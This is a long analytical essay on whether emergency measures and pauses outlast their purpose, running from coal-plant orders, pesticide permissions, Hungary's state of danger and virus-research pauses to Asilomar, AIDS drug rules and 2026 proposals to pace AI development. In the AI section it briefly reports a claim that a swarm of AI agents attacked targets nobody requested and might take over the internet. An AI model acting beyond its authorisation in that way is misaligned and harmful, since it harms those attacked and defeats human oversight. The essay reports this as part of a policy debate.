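Michigan, other states and environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in July 2025. On 11 September 2026 the federal appeal court in Washington ruled 3–0 against the Department of Energy. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the judges held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department itself, because states are mainly responsible for planning enough supply. "The mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" was not enough when the department had not said how severe or likely the shortfall was, or when and where it might happen.

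By then the first order had expired more than a year earlier. Wright could issue a 90-day order in a day, while the court needed nearly 14 months to review one. After losing, he issued the seventh, and the department asked the court to reconsider. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, arguing that the ruling limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court refused in early December (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The ruling makes the later orders much harder to defend, but opponents may still have to challenge them one at a time.

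### Banned pesticides every spring

In 2018 the European Union banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. But EU law lets a national government permit an unapproved pesticide for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". Sugar-beet growers plant seeds coated with neonicotinoids to protect the crop from aphids, which spread a disease called virus yellows. Governments began granting these growers emergency permission year after year.

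Campaigners at Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 emergency permissions for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. Sugar beet growers faced a real threat from aphids, which spread a disease that helped cut France's beet harvest by about 30 per cent in 2020. The EU's food safety agency reviewed 17 of the permissions for sugar beet in 2021 and found all of them justified, because growers lacked adequate alternatives. But aphids return every spring, so a danger that justified one exception would justify another the following year. Growers who expected permission also had less reason to look for alternatives.

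On 19 January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not use the emergency clause to permit seeds treated with products that EU law expressly prohibited. Pesticide Action Network Europe and others had brought the case in Belgium. Within days, France dropped its plan to allow such seeds for that season. The ruling left the clause available for other pesticides.

Growers then turned to ordinary legislation, and in July 2025 the French parliament voted to allow exceptions for acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that is legal in the EU but banned in France. More than two million people signed a petition against the law, and the Constitutional Council struck down the exceptions in August.

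Britain had left the EU, so the ruling did not apply there. Ministers permitted one neonicotinoid each year from 2021 to 2024, but growers could use it only if a forecast of the disease passed a set threshold. In 2021 the forecast was about 8 per cent, just below the 9 per cent threshold, and nobody used it. A new government refused permission in January 2025. The threshold fixed beforehand what evidence would cancel the exception, as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended after the swine flu programme.

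### Hungary's state of danger

Gárdos-Orosz and Burján (2025), in *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)*, describe the four years after Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" over Covid-19 in March 2020. The constitution did not list epidemics among the grounds for such a declaration. Under the constitution, emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them, but the governing parties, which held two-thirds of the seats, passed an act that let the government skip this step.

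The government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees by 2024, many of them unrelated to any emergency, including decrees on wine production, a special tax on sightseeing buses and teachers' right to strike. When one state of danger expired, the government declared another the same day. In 2022 parliament amended the constitution to make war in a neighbouring country grounds for a state of danger, and the war in Ukraine replaced the pandemic as the reason. A law of 410 articles had meanwhile moved a number of emergency provisions into ordinary law.

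Hungary had detailed written limits on emergency power, but they failed because the same party controlled both the government and the parliament that was supposed to check it. Parliament met throughout the pandemic but helped the government avoid parliamentary oversight. The Constitutional Court upheld every pandemic regulation it reviewed.

The state of danger lapsed on 13 May 2026, when a new government under Péter Magyar chose not to extend it, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026). But Magyar's government did extend a separate emergency over migration, which the government it defeated had declared in 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) objects that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

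### What happened to Covid powers elsewhere

Most democracies gave up their main Covid powers. England's last domestic restrictions ended in February 2022. Most of the remaining temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired a month later, two years after Parliament passed it. The American national emergency ended in April 2023, and the public health emergency ended that May.

Brooks, however, reports in *What is a State of Emergency* that even countries with strong democratic traditions were slow to give up emergency powers, and that some used them to limit protests. A few measures also outlived the emergency they were meant for. American law, for example, shields the makers of Covid vaccines, tests and treatments from most lawsuits, and in December 2024 the health secretary extended that protection to the end of 2029.

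Lockdowns are hard to keep for long because almost everyone feels them. Protection from lawsuits matters a great deal to a few companies, but most other people don't notice it, so its renewal attracts little opposition.

### Pauses on dangerous virus research

Exceptional measures can also halt work on a technology, and some of these halts have been hard to sustain. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists feared that such a virus might escape or that someone might copy it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work so that governments and scientists could discuss the risks.

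The pause lasted just over a year, about six times as long as planned, because the researchers had underestimated how long governments would need to write rules. In January 2013 they declared it over for countries that had settled the conditions for the work. American funding still had to wait for a new review process, which was in place within weeks.

The US government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and bird flu. It stopped funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This initially halted 21 projects, but officials exempted 10 of them over the next three years. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

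In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The previous administration had issued an updated review policy a year earlier, and it was to take effect the next day. Trump gave his science office 120 days to replace that policy. The deadline passed in September with no new policy, and the pause continued.

These pauses lasted longer than promised while officials and scientists waited for rules. The delay resembles a ratchet, but in the first two cases they resumed the research once they had the rules. Researchers wanted to resume their work, understood the subject better than most officials, and had a respectable argument that studying dangerous viruses helps to prepare for them. Anyone who might die in an accidental pandemic had a reason to want the research to stay paused, but few people knew about the pauses.

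### What the lasting measures have in common

The table leaves out the 2025 pause, because it had passed its deadline without a clear outcome.

| Measure | Fixed term | Who decided whether it continued | Who gained from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | One year | The president | Presidents, who kept the powers | Over half still in force in early 2026 |
| Campbell plant orders | 90 days | The energy secretary | The coal industry, and an administration that supports it | Six renewals |
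| Neonicotinoid permissions | 120 days | National ministries | Beet growers and seed companies | Repeated until the court ruled |
| Hungary's state of danger | Varied | The government and its majority | The government | Six years, with short breaks |
| US Covid emergency | One year | The president, unless Congress passed a law | Health agencies and the administration | Ended after three years |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Two years | Parliament | Ministers and public services | Mostly expired on time |
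| 2012 flu pause | 60 days | The researchers | The public, if it prevented an accident | Ended after a year |
| 2014 funding pause | None | Federal officials | The public, if it prevented an accident | Ended after three years |

Seven of the eight measures had a fixed term, so having one does not distinguish the two groups. The most persistent American measures had short terms. An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to continue a measure, but it has little effect if that person wants to continue it and can renew it with a signature. This is why Ackerman's rising majorities change who has to agree to a renewal, as well as how often.

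Who decides whether to renew a measure explains more, though not everything. In the first four cases the executive could renew the measure alone or with a loyal majority. The formal rules were the same for the American Covid emergency, but it ended because by 2023 enough members of both parties wanted it to end.

The difference in who gains fits these cases best. The lasting measures steadily benefited a government or an organised industry and spread the burden thinly over electricity customers, bees or political opponents. The virus pauses burdened a small, articulate profession and spread the benefit over everyone. If this is right, Higgs's mechanism implies that permissions to use a risky technology will tend to outlast their emergency, while pauses will tend to end early unless somebody has a strong interest in enforcing them.

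Outsiders intervened in three of the four lasting cases. European judges ended the neonicotinoid permissions, American judges ruled against the first Campbell order, and Hungarian voters replaced the government. Each intervention took more than a year.

Eight cases cannot establish any of this. The list probably contains too many measures that lasted, because those attract lawsuits and academic papers, while a measure that lapses quietly leaves little trace. It is also easy to find a pattern afterwards. If four of the eight measures shared a trait by luck alone, the chance that they would be exactly the four that lasted is one in 70. But someone who checked 20 such traits, all unrelated to the outcome and to each other, would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one that matched perfectly. "Who gains" is also vague enough that a determined reader could fill in that column differently.

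A fairer test would examine every measure taken under a single law, including the forgotten ones. The Energy Department's emergency orders would suit this test well. POWER counts more than 40 since May 2025, some for storms and heatwaves and others for plants about to retire. The same officials issued them under the same 90-day limit, so comparing them could show whether officials renewed orders because the danger continued or because someone wanted the plant kept open.

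## Whether the argument leads to reform or to circumvention

An exceptional measure can also end because lawmakers change the ordinary rules so that nobody needs the exception. Two disputes are old enough to show whether that happened. In the 1970s biologists wanted to halt some of their own experiments, and in the 1980s people with AIDS wanted drugs faster than the law allowed. The claims people made about AI in 2026 are too recent to judge, but they differ widely, and some lead more directly towards legislation than others.

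### Biologists halt their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a much simpler method, so many laboratories could soon do similar work without asking anyone.

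In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Nobody had the legal power to enforce the halt, but as far as anyone knows, scientists observed it.

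About 140 scientists attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the halt with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Some were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. Some participants had resisted any rules, but lawyers helped change their minds on the last evening by explaining that scientists could be liable for accidents.

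The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants, but companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

The halt broke no law and bypassed no regulator, but critics complained that a small profession had decided a public question by itself. Senator Edward Kennedy said of the scientists that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. The organisers of the scientists' meeting chose whom to invite, kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and admitted journalists only if they held their reports until the end.

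Kennedy was right about the agenda, since questions about weapons needed no special expertise in bacteria. But he was less fair about the secrecy, because Berg's group had published its warning before any official asked for one and had named a federal agency to take over.

People who lived near the laboratories helped set the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for moderately risky experiments. In the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings where Harvard scientists argued on both sides. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, later extended it, and appointed a review board of residents from outside the field. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the NIH required. In February 1977 the council made these recommendations law for everyone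 in the city, including companies.

This was close to the kind of citizens' panel Cremer and Kemp want for existential risks. The residents did not panic, and they closed a gap the experts had left. The rules didn't obviously drive research away. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, though Harvard and MIT probably mattered more than the ordinance.

Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s and passed none of them. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, pointing to new evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* would not easily turn into a dangerous germ. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and exempted most experiments within a few years. In the 1978 revision, Joseph Califano, the health secretary, also opened more committee places to people from outside the field.

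The loosening may have been a sensible response to evidence, because scientists had imposed the precautions when they knew very little. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), gave more weight to competition between countries and the new biotechnology industry's interest in lighter rules. Both explanations can be true, since the people with the best evidence also had the most to gain from looser rules. The exception led to guidelines and a city law, but not to a federal statute.

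### AIDS patients demand drugs

AIDS activists made an emergency claim in the opposite direction. By the end of 1987, doctors had reported about 50,000 American cases, and more than half of those patients had died. The FDA had approved one drug, AZT, that March. A trial that took several years was no use to someone with a year or two to live.

Some patients went around the law by forming buyers' clubs, which brought in unapproved drugs from abroad. Others pressed the government to change its rules. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in March 1987, demonstrated on Wall Street that month against slow approvals and the price of AZT. In May the FDA issued a rule letting companies give promising drugs to desperately ill patients outside a trial, but few drugs reached patients this way. In July 1988 the agency said it would tolerate people importing small amounts of unapproved drugs for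 their own use.

On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested more than 170 of them. ACT UP's members had studied the approval process and arrived with detailed demands, including an end to trials that gave dying people a placebo. Ten days later the FDA published new procedures for speeding up drugs for life-threatening diseases. The protest doesn't explain the change on its own, because a deregulation task force under Vice-President George H. W. Bush had already asked for the procedures, and industry and conservative politicians had wanted faster approvals for years.

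Officials then widened access further. From 1989 more than 20,000 people received ddI, a second AIDS drug, while researchers were still testing it. In December 1992, after publishing a proposal and taking comments, the FDA issued its *accelerated approval* rule. The rule let the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For an AIDS drug this could be a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In return, the company had to run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether patients lived longer or felt better. If it failed to do so, the FDA could withdraw the drug.

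The rule fits the definition of reform well because it went through ordinary procedure, needed no declaration of emergency, and covered any serious disease. Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996) describes how activists taught themselves virology and statistics and won seats on the committees that designed trials.

### The trials that nobody finished

A surrogate endpoint can mislead. The Concorde trial, whose first results appeared in 1993, gave AZT immediately to some people who had HIV but no symptoms, and to others only once they fell ill. Those treated early had more CD4 cells, but after three years 92 per cent of them were alive, compared with 94 per cent of those who had waited. The difference could have been due to chance, but early treatment had plainly not produced the benefit expected from the higher cell counts.

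Some activists changed their minds. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had broken away from ACT UP, infuriated other activists by asking the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir without a larger trial. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995, and it became one of the first drugs of its type used in the combinations that soon cut AIDS deaths sharply. The group was wrong to fear that saquinavir might be useless, but it was right to worry more broadly that companies would stop looking for proof that a drug worked once they could sell it.

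Once a drug is on sale, its maker gains little from finishing a trial that might take it off the market. Patients who can already get the drug also have less reason to risk a placebo, as with the Covid-19 vaccines. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Some of the 104 approvals were recent, so counting all of them overstates the problem.

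Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a withdrawal could take. The FDA approved it in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because its maker contested the proposal.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw a drug through a quicker procedure. The 1992 bargain had given patients and companies faster access from the start, but its requirement for confirmatory trials took thirty years to become enforceable.

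### Claims about AI in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed both institutional failure and an emergency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He made the emergency claim in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He also wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors.

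A forecast with a date is useful because by September 2027 anyone will be able to judge whether such a swarm looks possible. But people who accept some version of the warning have responded to it in several ways.

Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), he planned to argue that human survival was at stake. Only the president can formally declare an emergency, so the speech changed no law. Sanders was using the word to prompt ordinary legislation, as the British House of Commons did in 2019.

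Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies support the bill.

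A bill goes through ordinary governance, since legislators can amend it, courts can review it, and voters can punish its sponsors. The weaknesses of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, are in the drafting. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and prosecutors could argue that this already describes models on sale today. Its pause also ends with an event instead of a date, like the pauses on dangerous virus research, which lasted longer than promised.

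The bill has been stalled in a Senate committee since September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and Sanders is far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### Anthropic slows itself down

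*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside each company. The legislation would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and give the government a role in setting the pace. Amodei proposes this instead of a general pause, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

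Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

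These steps break no rule and need nobody's permission, but nobody outside can insist on them either. The embedded evaluators can report what they see, but the delay ends in January unless Anthropic extends it, and in February the company dropped an earlier promise to pause.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. These claims can both be right. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, six weeks is half of it, but the world gains very little time because other companies keep working. This is a strong argument for a rule that covers every company.

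It also invites the charge of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase about the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for the companies already there. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) supports regulation but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

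This argument has some merit. In the September essay, Amodei himself said that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that slows every company equally keeps the leader ahead, but one that applies only to the most advanced models would let the others catch up, so the benefit to the leader depends largely on whom the law covers.

Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry trying to shield itself would normally ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz instead objects that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so other companies could match them and still be unsafe.

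### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If one company cannot gain much time by slowing down alone, several could agree to slow down together. That may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could well be one.

Amodei acknowledged this in September and said companies would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for an exemption (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged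 agreement, which they say makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

The complaint relies on what executives said in public and contains no leaked documents. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

Even if the companies were sincere, their agreement would probably still be illegal. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court replied that such an argument should be made to Congress, which could grant an exemption. The companies have a better defense if they shared safety methods without agreeing on a pace, or if each decided separately to slow down, since neither is an agreement to compete less.

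This proposal comes closer to breaking a law than any of the other AI proposals, but it also has the clearest reviewer, a judge who can stop it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

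Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a legal emergency route for something similar. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which gives participants a defence to antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and agreements expire after five years unless officials renew them. The government used the section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to reduce or delay production would stretch its purpose, but its safeguards would suit a narrow waiver.

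### An accord and a request

The White House has preferred agreements to legislation. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early December, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

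This was quick, and the text is public. But the accord bypasses both Congress and the procedure the FDA followed in 1992, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and has to consider objections. Anyone who thinks the standards are too weak has nothing to challenge in court. A company that broke its promises might face a consumer protection case for deceiving the public, but only if regulators chose to bring one. The deadlines apply to the companies' first steps, and a later administration could let the arrangement lapse.

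An informal request leaves even less to review. In early December, the *New York Times* cited unnamed sources in reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear was that China might steal the work. The NSA has disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

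In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and are making it harder for their models to help develop new attacks. They do not mention a pause, but they seem to politely refuse one by repeating the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

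If the request was made, a company could in theory refuse, but a request from a security agency may feel like an order because Anthropic had already lost Pentagon business that year after refusing the government's terms. Nobody has reported an end date. VandeHei writes that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the handling of the cryptography findings was sensible. The public still does not know on what grounds the agency may ask a company to stop.

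### The cases side by side

| Case | Claim | Actor | What was bypassed | Later change in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on DNA experiments, 1974–75 | New organisms might spread disease | Biologists | The public's say in the decision | NIH guidelines in 1976, Cambridge ordinance in 1977, no federal statute |
| AIDS drugs, 1987–92 | Patients would die before approval | Patients and activists | Import rules, and full proof before sale | Accelerated approval in 1992, tightened in 2022 |
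| Superintelligence bill, 2026 | AI could escape human control | Sanders and Casar | Nothing | None yet |
| Training delay, 2026 | Safety work needs time to catch up | Anthropic | No legal rule, but the public had no say | None yet, though Amodei proposes a law |
| Talks between rivals, 2026 | No company can safely slow down alone | AI companies | Possibly antitrust law | None yet, and a lawsuit |
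| White House accord, 2026 | AI companies need outside checks soon | The president and companies | Congress and formal rulemaking | None yet |
| Reported cryptography pause, 2026 | Rivals could steal code-breaking methods | The NSA, which disputes it | Public disclosure and any formal order | None known |

### What seems to help

The biologists and the AIDS activists both made their case in public, and both had an agency to take it to. Those agencies mattered because scientists needed the NIH's money and companies needed the FDA's approval. No American agency has similar control over AI developers, who pay for their own research and need no licence to sell a model. Amodei and Sanders disagree about a pause, but both are asking Congress to create that kind of control.

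Deadlines had less effect than one might expect. Cambridge's three-month halt focused attention, although the council had to extend it. Confirmatory trials also had completion dates, but companies missed them for decades with few consequences. The accord's deadline of 31 December will be a fair test of whether the six companies behave differently under the president's scrutiny but without legal enforcement.

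It also helped when people who stood to lose could object. Cambridge's residents obtained rules that covered companies, which the scientists had not thought to ask for. Patients who took a drug that did not work were in a much weaker position because few of them could find out, which may be why Congress took so long to act. But objectors do not always push for stricter rules. Biologists, who stood to lose from strict guidelines, helped defeat every bill in Congress, and the consumers suing the AI companies are objecting to caution.

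The two completed cases support different conclusions about how much public involvement reform needs. Asilomar produced workable rules in under two years partly because so few people took part and nearly all of them wanted the research to continue. The AIDS rules came from years of public conflict. The 1974 halt also never faced a hard test. The danger turned out to be much smaller than feared, and the scientists gave up a few months of work when the biotechnology industry barely existed, whereas AI companies would give up far more.

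Publicly calling for a slowdown may now carry legal risk. Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking their competitors to stop, and nobody sued them, but when Amodei published a similar appeal, it was evidence in an antitrust case within a week. If the plaintiffs win because of those public statements, executives who want to discuss slowing down will have good reason to do it in private.
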